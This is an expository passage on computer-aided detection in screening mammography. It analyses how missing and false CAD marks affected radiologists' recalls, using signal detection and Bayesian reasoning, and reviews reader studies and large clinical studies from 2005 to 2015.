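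The radiologists may have treated a missing prompt as they were used to treating a colleague's decision not to flag a feature. In many of the UK centres that Hartswood and Procter visited, the second reader of a mammogram could see the first reader's decision and notes. First readers sometimes labelled a feature as benign to show that they had considered it. One reader said that if the first reader labels something a composite shadow (an effect of overlapping tissue) and the second reader passes over it too, it is probably not significant. Another said that second readers sometimes decided against a recall because the first reader had thought the feature was nothing. During the PROMAM study, one radiologist compared seeing a prompt to reading second. A colleague who leaves a film unflagged has at least looked at it and formed an opinion, and it would be natural to assume the same of CAD.

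Hartswood, Procter and colleagues studied readers at work during the ImageChecker trial (*‘Repairing’ the Machine*, 2003). *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, including Hartswood and Procter, 2005) reports that the observations took about a month in total and covered both the trial and everyday screening. The observers filmed readers and asked them to think aloud. Some readers used a missing mark as evidence for not recalling a woman. Conversely, one reader said that a prompt would probably lead her to recall a woman with dense breasts, whose case she would probably have let go without it.

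The same readers formed beliefs about what CAD would and would not mark, and often predicted a mark before looking. They also noticed that CAD missed features they considered obvious.

These observations are the most direct evidence from that period that downgrading happened. The published accounts do not record how often it happened or whether it led a reader to miss a cancer. Thinking aloud also reveals downgrading much better than it reveals reduced search, because readers cannot comment on a feature they have not noticed. The team's 2005 statement that it had found no evidence of reduced search in the trial or the follow-up studies is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

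### Doubtful normal cases in the trial

Alberdi and colleagues also found signs of reassurance in the trial's data. They treated either of the two "discuss" decisions as doubt. When a reader had doubts about a normal case without CAD, the same reader's decision with CAD tended to be closer to "no recall". The shift was statistically significant, and they did not find it among cancers.

Regression to the mean weakens this comparison. Readers are inconsistent, and they do not recall most normal cases. If an analyst picks out the normal cases on which a reader happened to be doubtful once, the reader's other decisions on those cases will tend to be closer to "no recall" even if CAD has no effect. Regression would also tend to move doubtful cancers towards "recall", but no such shift appeared, which suggests that regression was not the whole explanation.

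The 2005 paper has a better comparison because it does not select cases by the reader's earlier answer. On normal cases that CAD left unmarked, false recalls fell from 163 of 1,050 decisions (15.5%) when readers worked without CAD to 102 of 1,050 (9.7%) when they used it, a statistically significant drop. On normal cases that CAD marked, false recalls rose from 936 (18.9%) to 987 (20.0%), which was not significant. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the trial's overall specificity stayed the same.

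The same people read the same films both times, so a difference between groups of readers cannot explain this result. Missing marks influenced the readers, and on normal cases the influence was helpful, but the result does not show how it worked. Readers will make fewer false recalls if they treat ambiguous features as less suspicious, but also if they search less and therefore find fewer of those features.

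### Stricter readers or less accurate ones

The follow-up studies included enough unmarked cancers to compare the cancers missed with the false recalls avoided. Readers with CAD recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers and fewer of the unmarked normal cases than readers without it. The two groups could have differed in their decision criterion, which is how much suspicion they required before recalling a woman, or in discriminability, which is how well they told cancers from normal cases. Signal detection theory provides a separate estimate of each. The calculation below uses only percentages published by Alberdi and colleagues, who did not make the calculation themselves.

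The theory assumes that each case produces some level of suspicion in the reader. Suspicion varies among normal cases along a bell curve, and among cancers along another bell curve with a higher average. The reader recalls every case above a fixed level. Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the distance of the reader's cut-off from the midpoint between them, so a higher *c* means a stricter reader. If *H* is the share of cancers recalled and *F* is the share of normal cases recalled, then

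*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Readers with CAD recalled 21% of unmarked cancers and 6% of unmarked normal cases. Here *z*(0.21) is −0.81 and *z*(0.06) is −1.55, which gives a *d′* of 0.75 and a *c* of 1.18.

The table compares unmarked cancers with unmarked normal cases, and incorrectly marked cancers with marked normal cases, so the cases in each comparison looked alike on the printout. The middle rows leave out the four unmarked cancers that were probably invisible.

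| Type of case | Condition | Cancers recalled | Normal cases recalled | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | Without CAD | 46% | 12% | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Unmarked | With CAD | 21% | 6% | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Unmarked, probably visible | Without CAD | 54% | 12% | 1.28 | 0.54 |
| Unmarked, probably visible | With CAD | 33% | 6% | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Incorrectly marked | Without CAD | 66% | 13% | 1.54 | 0.36 |
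| Incorrectly marked | With CAD | 53% | 8% | 1.48 | 0.66 |

On unmarked cases, readers with CAD were both stricter about recalling and worse at telling cancers from normal cases. If the readers without CAD had kept their *d′* of 1.07 but recalled only 6% of normal cases, they would have recalled about 32% of the cancers. They actually recalled 46%, compared with 21% for the readers with CAD. A stricter criterion therefore accounts for 14 points of that 25-point difference, and lower discriminability for the other 11. For the probably visible cancers, the criterion accounts for 15 of the 21 points.

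Readers' stricter criterion for recall explains almost all of the drop in recalled cancers on incorrectly marked cases. The stricter criterion alone would have lowered recall of the cancers from 66% to 55%, and the actual figure was 53%.

The loss of discriminability is much less certain than the change in criterion. If every decision is treated as independent, the fall of 0.33 in *d′* on unmarked cases has a standard error of about 0.20 and could be due to chance, while the rise of 0.54 in *c* has a standard error of only about 0.10. The calculation also assumes that readers' suspicion varies as much among cancers as among normal cases, and it treats each group of readers as one person. If members of a group have different criteria, pooling their decisions usually makes *d′* look too low.

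The recall figures cannot show whether readers downgraded unmarked cases or searched them less. The change in criterion cannot simply be attributed to downgrading and the loss of discriminability to reduced search, because reduced search can produce much the same figures as strictness. Suppose that readers with CAD passed half of the unmarked cases after hardly looking at them, and read the other half as carefully as unaided readers did. They would recall half as many normal cases (6%) and half as many cancers (23%), which is very close to what happened. For the probably visible cancers, this model predicts 27% and strictness alone predicts 39%, and the observed 33% is halfway between them.

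Skipping explains the results for incorrectly marked cases less well. To reduce recall of normal cases from 13% to 8% by skipping, readers would have had to skip about two in five cases, and they would then have recalled only 41% of the cancers. But the two studies used different readers, so the greater strictness on these cases may be unrelated to CAD. In the trial, which compared each reader's decisions with and without CAD, CAD reduced false recalls of unmarked normal cases but not of marked ones. The trial therefore independently supports only the extra strictness on unmarked cases.

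### Whether relying on a missing mark is a mistake

Alberdi and colleagues pointed out that readers may be rational to take some reassurance from a missing mark. Bayes' rule shows how much reassurance a missing mark should give. The odds of cancer in a case with no marks are the odds before seeing the CAD output, multiplied by the share of cancers that CAD leaves unmarked and divided by the share of normal cases that it leaves unmarked.

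Each set of 60 cases in the trial contained one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked normal cases. The sets averaged 20 cancers and 40 normal cases, so at the midpoints of these ranges, CAD left about 7.5% of cancers (1.5 of 20) and 21% of normal cases (8.5 of 40) unmarked. The ratio of these shares is 0.35, so a missing mark cut the odds of cancer to about a third of their previous value.

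If 8 in every 1,000 women have cancer, CAD would leave an average of 0.6 of the 8 cancers and about 211 of the 992 normal cases unmarked. Cancer would then be present in about 3 of every 1,000 unmarked cases, so readers who noticed that unmarked cases were safer than average were right. The counts in the 2005 paper imply slightly fewer unmarked normal cases, 21 of 120, which would raise the rate to 3.4 per 1,000.

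The same habit was much more dangerous in the follow-up set, where nine of the 27 unmarked cases (33%) were cancers, compared with about 15% of unmarked cases in the trial's sets. Half of all the cases in the follow-up set were cancers, so a missing mark still carried some information, but it only halved the odds of cancer. Readers who gave missing marks as much weight as they had deserved in the trial would have trusted them too much.

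The balance of harms and benefits would be different in ordinary screening. If the percentages from the follow-up studies applied to those 1,000 women, CAD would cause readers to miss about 0.15 more unmarked cancers and make about 13 fewer false recalls of unmarked normal cases, or one extra missed cancer for roughly every 85 false recalls avoided. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because readers recall fewer women in a clinic than in a test and the cancers in the set were unusually difficult. Alberdi and colleagues cite Joachim Meyer's research on warning systems, which holds that failing to respond to a hazard because no warning sounded is not necessarily an error and may do more good than harm, depending on the circumstances. How many avoided false recalls justify one missed cancer is a decision for those who run a screening programme, but individual readers may be making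 it without realising.

A stronger objection to relying on missing marks is that readers need reassurance mainly about ambiguous signs, and CAD is least reliable on difficult cancers. The cut in the odds to a third is an average over all cancers. Counting each reader's decision separately, CAD in the trial failed to mark correctly about 14% of the cancers that readers recalled without its help, but 58% of those they missed. If the share of cancers with no mark at all rises in the same proportion, CAD would leave about 17% of the difficult cancers unmarked, compared with 21% of normal cases. A missing mark would then reduce the odds of a difficult cancer by only about a fifth. A reader who applied the average to an ambiguous sign would be far too reassured by the missing mark.

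Alberdi and colleagues doubted that readers could completely ignore missing marks. They also argued that telling readers to do so could be "normatively incorrect", meaning that it would lead to worse decisions than using the information properly. They proposed looking for a rule of thumb that would give a missing mark roughly the right weight, but had not yet worked one out. The rule would need to distinguish mammograms on which the reader has seen nothing suspicious from those with an ambiguous sign.

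### The argument over complacency

In Skitka and Mosier's flight-instrument experiments, participants knew that the automated aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were completely reliable, but many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. The researchers attributed the omission errors to complacency or reduced vigilance. In a 2004 paper, the City University team similarly suggested that missing marks may have made some readers complacent.

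By 2009 Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues had come to object to the word because it passes a value judgement on the people who make the errors. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009) cites Moray's argument that the fault often lies in the design of the tool, and Wickens and Dixon's argument that people with a heavy workload may knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save their attention for other tasks. The comparison with aviation was also imperfect. The handbook chapter notes that readers of mammograms could consult only the films and CAD's output, neither of which was fully reliable.

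The paper uses Meyer's distinction between compliance, which means acting because a warning system has given a warning, and reliance, which means not acting because the system indicates that all is well. A reader who recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark has complied too readily, and one who passes a cancer because it has no mark has relied on the system too much.

Designers had set the CAD software to miss few cancers, which meant that it produced many false marks. Readers would therefore learn from experience to dismiss marks, which were usually wrong, and to rely on their absence, which was usually right. The 2009 paper calls this normative reliance because it follows from sound reasoning about the tool's record. Such reliance helps to explain why the harmful effects that Alberdi and colleagues found could, as they reported, coexist with mistrust of the tool, which is hard to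 explain if the cause is too much faith in computers.

False marks could also reduce search even if readers did not rely on the prompts. Readers tried to work out why each mark was there, which took time and attention they could have spent on the rest of the film. Many obviously false marks around a cancer could also lead a reader to dismiss the correct one. Either process might help explain why readers with CAD did slightly worse on the correctly marked cancers in the follow-up, if that difference was real.

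The team's case against complacency is more convincing about whether readers are to blame than about how they behave, because a reader who knowingly saves effort on unmarked cases, as Wickens and Dixon describe, still searches less. Alberdi and colleagues also kept complacency as one of several routes in their diagram of possible causes. They noted that people sometimes make less effort when they share a task with others, and suggested that the mere presence of a computer aid might have the same effect, even on someone who does not trust it.

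The causes need different remedies. Requiring readers to record a decision before they see the marks would make open downgrading harder. But readers could still set a stricter threshold because they expect the marks, and the extra step might add to the time pressure that makes them search less. The handbook chapter suggests occasionally adding fictitious cases with wrong CAD output to the normal workload, so that readers remember what the software's failures look like, though the team expected this to be controversial.

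Alberdi and colleagues thought other researchers were too optimistic in assuming that the problem would disappear as readers gained experience with CAD. With experience, readers learn that the software can fail, but they also see many more unmarked mammograms that turn out to be normal. They may learn to recognise some of the cancers that CAD tends to miss, but most easily those they would have found without it.

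## Gains on marked cancers and losses on unmarked ones, 2005 to 2013

The City University team suspected that the HTA trial had found no overall effect because prompts helped readers with the cancers CAD marked and hindered them with those it left unmarked. The team used the trial's raw data to test this first on whole cases, then on individual features of the films, and then on readers of different ability.

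### Changes of mind in the trial

In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues paired the decisions each reader made on the same cancer with and without CAD. From the 2,988 pairs, they selected the 422 in which the reader recalled the woman in only one of the two decisions.

| CAD's output on the cancer | Recalled only with CAD | Recalled only without CAD | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | 147 | 113 | +34 |
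| No correct mark | 73 | 89 | −16 |

Ordinary inconsistency probably explains most of the 422, but it should not push the two rows in opposite directions. If correct marks made no difference, a contrast this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

That figure treats each change of mind as independent, although up to 50 of them could concern the same cancer. Alberdi and colleagues therefore ran another test with each cancer as one unit. They calculated how much the share of readers who missed each cancer changed with CAD, then compared the cancers CAD had marked correctly with the rest. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.045). This is useful because the tests in the 2004 experiment could not show whether the effect would extend to other cancers.

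Both tests show that the change in readers' detection differed between marked and unmarked cancers, but not that readers gained on one group and lost on the other. If each change of mind were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 147 to 113 would occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 89 to 73 more than 20% of the time. For whole cases, the trial therefore provides moderate evidence of a gain on marked cancers and weak evidence of a loss on unmarked ones.

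The gain was also much smaller than it could have been. Without CAD, readers missed cancers in 741 of 2,994 decisions, and CAD had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those. If readers had acted on all the correct marks and lost nothing elsewhere, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. Burhenne's figures had implied a possible rise of about 16 points. In fact, readers with CAD still missed correctly marked cancers 279 times, only 35 fewer than before. They also missed 18 more of the other cancers, which left a net improvement of 17 decisions, or 0.6 points. (These totals include a few decisions without a partner, so they differ slightly from the table.)

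Alberdi and colleagues concluded that the beneficial and harmful effects had offset each other. The figures support this, but even without losses, the gain would have been only 1.2 points, probably too small for the trial to detect. The result was null mainly because readers seldom acted on correct marks for cancers they would otherwise have missed. Readers dismissed many marks as false, including some that the team found were correct.

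### Which features readers circled

The trial had counted any recall of a woman with cancer as a success, regardless of which features had worried the reader. To identify those features, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008, *CAD in mammography*) went back to the paper forms, on which readers had graded each circled feature from 1 to 5.

An expert radiologist used biopsy reports to locate the cancer on each film. A member of the team then traced the cancer and CAD's marks onto a transparent sheet and laid the sheet over each reader's form to see which circles matched. Compiling the data took six months, according to *CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, AuntMinnieEurope's report on the team's conference talk.

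The team had documents for 59 of the 60 cancers. The number of reports is 2,889 in the 2008 paper but 5,839 in AuntMinnieEurope. Fifty readers judging 59 cancers twice would produce 5,900 reports, so 2,889 is probably the number of reader-cancer pairs. The main analysis left out 14 cancers that all 50 readers had recalled both with and without CAD. The other 45 showed 82 cancer features. CAD had correctly marked 48, marked one as the wrong type of abnormality, and left 33 unmarked.

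The team counted a feature as suspicious if the reader graded it 3 or more, meaning that the reader thought it was cancer or could not rule it out. The table shows how the share of readers who circled a feature, or judged it suspicious, changed with CAD.

| Cancer features | Number | Change in share circled | Change in share judged suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 48 | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
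| Not correctly marked | 34 | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| All | 82 | −1.0 points | −0.4 points |

The changes across all 82 features were not significant, which matches the trial's null result. The changes within the two groups were significant, but the rise in suspicion of correctly marked features was barely so, with a lower 95% confidence bound of 0.01 points. For features that CAD had not correctly marked, the corresponding bound was a loss of 1.2 points. AuntMinnieEurope reports that readers were more likely to circle areas that CAD had left unmarked, which is the reverse of the published result.

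The loss is clearer for features than for whole cases. This could be because many cancers have more than one visible feature, so a reader who overlooks an unmarked feature may still recall the woman because of a marked one.

The figure of about 13.5% for recalls made for the wrong reason also comes from these forms and covers the 45 less obvious cancers. Alberdi and colleagues classified a recall as "false-target" if the reader had not identified any cancer feature as suspicious, or at least as the most suspicious feature on the films. Without CAD, readers recalled the woman in 67% of decisions on these cancers but identified the cancer in only 58% of decisions. Further tests might still find a cancer the reader had not identified, but they would start from misleading information.

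Readers made 196 false-target recalls with CAD and 196 without. The number should have been higher with CAD if false marks often led readers to recall women for the wrong reason. The same reader made a false-target recall of the same cancer both times in only 78 cases. When the reader's two decisions differed, the other decision was usually not to recall the woman at all. False-target recalls did not conceal a general loss from CAD in the trial. The exact percentage is less certain because it depends on the team's definition and on one expert's judgement of where the cancers were.

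When CAD marked a healthy area on a cancer case, the share of readers who circled it rose by 12.3 percentage points and the share who judged it suspicious rose by 4.9 points. When CAD marked a cancer feature, both shares rose by 2.8 points in the same analysis. Alberdi and colleagues regarded the extra suspicion as unintended, since CAD was meant to draw attention to features without assessing them. A radiologist in the audience at the talk disagreed, saying that raising suspicion "is exactly what CAD is for". Even so, the marks raised suspicion more on healthy tissue than on cancer.

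### The balance between gains and losses

The overall effect of CAD on sensitivity depends on three quantities. Let *f* be the share of cancer features that CAD marks correctly, *G* the average gain on those features, and *L* the average loss on the others. Then

net change = *f* × *G* − (1 − *f*) × *L*.

In the 2008 study, CAD correctly marked 48 of 82 features, so *f* was 0.585. With a gain of 2.0 points on marked features and a loss of 3.7 on unmarked ones, the net change is 0.585 × 2.0 − 0.415 × 3.7, or about −0.4 points, which matches the paper's figure for all features.

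The net change is zero when *f* equals *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is about 65% for these features, slightly above the 59% that CAD marked. For whole cases, the gain is 1.6 points, the loss is 2.3 and *f* is 0.75, since CAD correctly marked about 45 of the 60 cancers. The net change is +0.6 points. The same readings therefore show a tiny loss when counted by feature and a tiny gain when counted by woman, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

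The formula also suggests that, if readers' behaviour stays the same, each 10-point increase in the share of features marked would add about 0.6 points (a tenth of *G* + *L*) to the share that readers judge suspicious. Even if CAD marked every cancer feature, the gain over reading without it would be only 2.0 points. The three-point rise in the trial's second experiment was somewhat larger, but readers had previously missed all the cancers in that set, so there was more room for improvement.

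*G* and *L* would probably change if the software changed much. Strigini and colleagues warned that readers might become less attentive as they came to trust the software more. The loss on each unmarked cancer would then grow as such cancers became rarer. They also thought readers might not notice an improvement, because so few screened women have cancer that a reader rarely sees CAD miss one.

### Why the losses were smaller than in 2004

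The trial's loss on cancers without a correct mark was only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 13 points for incorrectly marked cancers and 25 for unmarked ones in the 2004 experiment. Difficulty does not explain the difference, because the trial's readers recalled 43% of these cancers without CAD, so their recall rate could have fallen much further. Readers in 2004 recalled an average of 57% of the equivalent cancers without CAD.

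Differences between the two groups of readers in 2004 are a more likely explanation. If the group with CAD was more reluctant to recall anyone, all the losses would look larger. The trial avoided this problem by comparing readers with themselves. Its readers improved slightly on the correctly marked cancers, whereas the 2004 group with CAD did worse on them.

The software also failed in different ways on the two sets of films, since completely unmarked cancers were much rarer in the trial. Most of the unmarked features in the 2008 study were therefore probably on films with marks elsewhere, which still gave the reader a reason to look again. Some may have belonged to a cancer that CAD had marked in another place.

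The trial included between three and six cancers with no marks, and it does not rule out a large loss on them. The net loss on all cancers without a correct mark was 16 decisions, and ordinary inconsistency could have shifted that total by about 25 in either direction. If three cancers had no marks, a 25-point loss on them would be about 37 of 150 decisions, which is just compatible with the data. If six had no marks, the same loss would be about 75 decisions, which is too many unless readers made large gains on the incorrectly marked cancers.

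### Better readers and harder cancers

An average over 50 readers can also hide differences between them. The trial's organisers had found no evidence that prompts affected more and less able readers differently. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues examined whether CAD's effect depended on the reader's ability and how hard the cancer was to detect.

Povyakalo and colleagues defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. Difficulty averaged 0.24 across the 60 cancers and was 0 for the 18 that no reader missed. They measured a reader's discriminating ability, also without CAD, as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of normal cases recalled (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). A reader who recalled women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

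The team then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether a reader would recall a cancer, based on the cancer's difficulty and the reader's ability. The procedure could choose from several curved relationships and combinations of the two measures, adding a term only when the improvement in fit outweighed a penalty for complexity. The team fitted one model to the decisions with CAD and another to those without it, and estimated CAD's effect as the difference between the predicted probabilities.

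A plot of these estimates suggested that CAD helped readers of medium ability with fairly easy cancers and hindered the best readers with harder ones. The team used the plot to choose dividing lines, then compared the actual decisions in the resulting groups:

- The 44 less discriminating readers, who scored below 0.65, recalled 1.6 points more of the 45 easier cancers with CAD (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8).
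- The six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with CAD (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). At least half of all readers had missed each of these cancers without CAD.

The 44 readers' percentage gain was smaller than the six readers' percentage loss, but it applied to more decisions. The 44 made 1,977 decisions on the easier cancers, so their gain amounts to about 32 additional recalls. The six made 89 decisions on the difficult cancers and lost about 13 recalls, or roughly two each. The trial's totals imply that CAD made almost no net difference to the remaining decisions, which were the 44 readers' decisions on difficult cancers and the six readers' decisions on easier ones.

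Povyakalo and colleagues drew the lines between groups where the plot showed the greatest contrast, then tested that contrast on the same data. This tends to exaggerate differences, and the confidence intervals do not allow for it. Thirteen decisions by six people would be weak evidence even if the team had chosen the groups in advance. The team described its analysis as exploratory.

Regression to the mean could also have produced much of the result. The team chose the six best readers by their performance without CAD, which was probably partly luck. Without CAD, the six recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the other 44 readers recalled 29%. With CAD, the six recalled about 26%. If their initial advantage on these cancers was entirely luck, regression alone would have brought them down to 29%, leaving only about three decisions to attribute to CAD.

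Povyakalo and colleagues replied that regression probably had little influence, because readers' discriminating ability did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity when they worked without CAD (*p* = 0.08). This is partly convincing. Without CAD, the six recalled 79% of all cancers, compared with 75% for the others, so they stood out mainly because they recalled fewer normal cases. Luck with normal cases would not make their later decisions on cancers worse. But a *p*-value of 0.08 with only 50 readers does not rule out a correlation, and the test covered all 60 cancers, including the 18 that nobody missed. On the difficult cancers, where the loss appeared, the six had an 11-point advantage that could have been partly luck.

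The 2008 study provides a better check because it measured each reader's ability across both conditions, so a lucky session without CAD could no longer make a reader look better in that condition alone. Alberdi and colleagues still estimated a significant loss for the best 10 to 20% of readers on features of moderate difficulty. But they analysed only features that CAD had correctly marked, so missing marks on those features cannot explain the loss. They suggested that the marks distracted these readers, or that readers had seen so many false marks that a mark on a doubtful feature made them less suspicious of it.

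The 2013 results do not clearly connect the experts' losses to missing marks either. The team analyzed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately and found no significant effect on the six readers for either kind of cancer. Its regression estimated the largest loss for correctly marked cancers, on which the predicted probability of recall fell from 71% to 28%. That estimate applies to a reader as able as the best one in the trial, a level of ability for which the model had the least data. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the team had also suggested at the 2008 talk that more discriminating readers were less likely to change their responses because of incorrect marks.

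CAD may have made some expert readers worse, but the trial gives no good reason to blame false-negative prompts. Its evidence on those prompts comes from the combined results for all readers, which showed small losses.

### When readers and software miss the same cancers

CAD can correct a reader's oversight only if it marks a cancer that the reader has missed. Before the team analysed the trial, Strigini and colleagues had explained why this might happen less often than expected from the separate miss rates of the reader and CAD.

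Suppose that, for a particular cancer, the reader working alone has a probability *h* of missing it and the software has a probability *m*. If the reader and the software examine the films separately, the probability that both miss this cancer is *m* × *h*. But *m* and *h* vary from one cancer to another. Across all cancers, the probability of a joint miss is

average *m* × average *h* + the covariance of *m* and *h*.

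The covariance measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together. It is zero if cancers that are hard for readers are no harder than average for software. If the same cancers are hard for both, it is positive, and the rate of joint misses is higher than the product of the two average miss rates.

The size of this effect can be estimated from figures published by Povyakalo and colleagues. The table uses the results of the 44 less discriminating readers when they read without CAD. The final column is calculated by assuming that readers and software miss cancers independently within each group.

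| Cancers | Number | Missed by readers | Missed by CAD | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 45 | 10.2% | 17.8% | 1.8% |
| Difficult | 15 | 70.7% | 73.3% | 51.8% |
| All | 60 | 25.3% | 31.7% | 14.3% |

If misses were independent across all 60 cancers, the joint miss rate would be 25.3% × 31.7%, or about 8%. The mixture of easier and difficult cancers raises it to about 14%. Nearly all the joint misses come from the 15 difficult cancers.

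The figures for CAD are slightly uncertain because this classification lists 41 correctly marked cancers and another table in the same paper lists 45, with no explanation of the difference. The 2005 paper by Alberdi and colleagues avoids this problem by giving a direct count for all 50 readers. In 427 of 2,994 decisions made without CAD (14.3%), a reader missed a cancer that CAD had also failed to mark correctly. Those data imply that CAD missed 25% of the cancers and readers missed 24.7%, so if their misses had been independent, both would have missed the cancer in only about 6% of decisions.

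CAD helped much less than it could have because it tended to miss the same cancers that readers missed. If the misses had been independent, CAD would have correctly marked about 18.5% of all cancers that readers would otherwise have missed, but the actual figure was 10.5%. This difference of about 8 percentage points is much larger than the 0.6 points of overall sensitivity that readers lost on cancers without a correct mark. However, the 8 points are missed opportunities, since readers would have overlooked those cancers without CAD as well.

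Alberdi and colleagues suggested tuning CAD to be more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if its average sensitivity did not improve. They also raised the possibility of adjusting it to each reader. In principle, CAD could then mark more of the subtle cancers and fewer of the obvious ones, which readers nearly always recall anyway. They acknowledged that any benefit would depend on the algorithm. Greater sensitivity to faint signs would probably produce more false marks, and readers would still have to recognise the correct marks among them, which they had often failed to do in the trial.

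## Computer-aided detection in everyday screening, 2006 to 2018

At least a third of the women in the City University team's test sets had cancer, compared with about five in a thousand in American screening. In screening, a reader's decision also affects a real patient. Readers in a clinic might rely on the absence of a CAD mark more than readers in a test do, because they rarely see CAD fail, or they might rely on it less, because a mistake matters more. From 2006 on, researchers in the United States and Britain published evidence from settings closer to everyday practice.

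### A reader study with ordinary cases

Stephen Taplin led a reader study at Group Health Cooperative, a Seattle-based health care system, and published it with Rutter and Lehman in 2006. They drew 441 mammograms from more than 56,000 taken between 1996 and 1998. The women had either stayed free of cancer for two years, developed it within one year, or developed it in the second year. Nineteen radiologists each read 341 of the mammograms with and without CAD. According to Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006), no earlier study of CAD had used a random sample from a screened population instead of selected visible cancers.

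CAD did not change the radiologists' overall sensitivity, and their specificity rose from 72% to 75%. But when CAD failed to mark a visible lesion, the radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read the same films without CAD. Taplin thought they might have been "deferring to CAD", and said the study showed how hard it was to ignore CAD. His team recommended training radiologists to recognise the features that CAD tends to miss, namely masses, asymmetries and distortions of the breast's structure.

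A different team in another country found an effect in the same direction, which supports the 2004 experiment. The same radiologists also read in both conditions, which avoids the earlier experiment's main weakness.

The gain in specificity is harder to apply to clinical practice. Medical Xpress calculates that CAD would spare 30 in every thousand women further tests. But these radiologists recalled 28% of healthy women when working without CAD, about three times the usual American rate, so they had many more false recalls to avoid.

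### What clinical records can show

To measure the effect of missing marks, researchers need to know which cancers CAD left unmarked and how often readers would have recalled them without CAD. A reader study can provide both. Most of the large clinical studies used only clinical records, which show whether the radiologist recalled the woman, and cancer registries, which show whether she had cancer. They could therefore compare sensitivity with and without CAD across all cancers, but not for unmarked cancers separately.

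In *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice*, Batchelor (2006) reported 341 cancers from one American practice, of which CAD left 34 (10%) unmarked. If missing marks lowered the recall of such cancers by 25 percentage points, as in the 2004 experiment, overall sensitivity would fall by only 2.5 points. Any gain on marked cancers would offset some or all of that fall. The practice detected 3.2 cancers per thousand mammograms both before and after it installed CAD.

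### Three studies of American practice

In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed the ImageChecker during those years, so the team could compare results at those seven before and after installation.

Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) extended the work to 2006 in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. According to NEJM Clinician, the study covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 facilities, 25 of which used CAD for an average of just over two years.

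Both studies used film mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read between 2003 and 2009. Of these radiologists, 82 always used CAD, 82 never did, and 107 used it for only some mammograms. Constance Lehman had also worked on Taplin's study.

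| Study | What it compared | Cancers read with CAD | Sensitivity without and with CAD | Specificity without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's 2007 study | Seven facilities before and after installing CAD | 156 | 80.4%, 84.0% | 90.2%, 87.2% |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2011 | 25 facilities before and after installing CAD | 1,013 | No change | 91.9%, 91.4% |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | Readings with and without CAD | 2,520 | 87.3%, 85.3% | 91.4%, 91.6% |
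| Lehman and colleagues, 107 radiologists | The same radiologists with and without CAD | About 1,700 (estimated) | 89.6%, 83.3% | 89.6%, 90.7% |

The clearest effect in the 2007 study was on healthy women. The recall rate at the seven facilities rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The rise in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance, and the number of cancers detected per thousand mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after). Fenton's team also estimated that CAD lowered overall accuracy across the 43 facilities. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

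False marks are the obvious cause of the extra recalls. Readers who take the absence of a mark as reassurance should recall fewer women, so that habit cannot explain the increase. The drop in specificity was much smaller in the 2011 study and absent in Lehman's, perhaps because readers had learned to dismiss more marks or because newer software placed fewer of them.

None of the three studies could rule out that CAD lowered readers' sensitivity for unmarked cancers. Fenton's team calculated that a reliable test of CAD's effect on overall sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. If 10% of the 156 cancers in the 2007 study had no mark, a 25-percentage-point drop in sensitivity for those cancers would have meant four fewer detections. Under the same assumptions, the 2011 study would have lost about 25 detections among 1,013 cancers. Even a modest gain in detecting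 marked cancers would conceal a loss of that size.

Cancer type can serve as a rough proxy for the missing record of CAD marks. CAD is better at marking calcifications than masses. Calcifications are often the visible sign of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, so CAD should help most with DCIS and leave more of the invasive cancers unmarked. After adjusting for differences between the women, Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists detected significantly more DCIS with CAD (1.2 cases per thousand mammograms, compared with 0.9 without). They detected slightly fewer invasive cancers (2.9 compared with 3.0), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Fenton's team had found the same pattern in 2007, also without a significant fall in invasive cancers. These results support the view that CAD helps radiologists detect more of the cancers it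 marks well, but they are only weak evidence that radiologists using it detect fewer of the others.

### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Across all 271 radiologists in Lehman's study, the two-point difference in sensitivity was not significant. The 107 who read mammograms both with and without CAD provide a better comparison, because comparing radiologists with themselves removes lasting differences in skill between them. Their sensitivity was 6.3 points lower with CAD, and their odds of recalling a woman with cancer were about half as high (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

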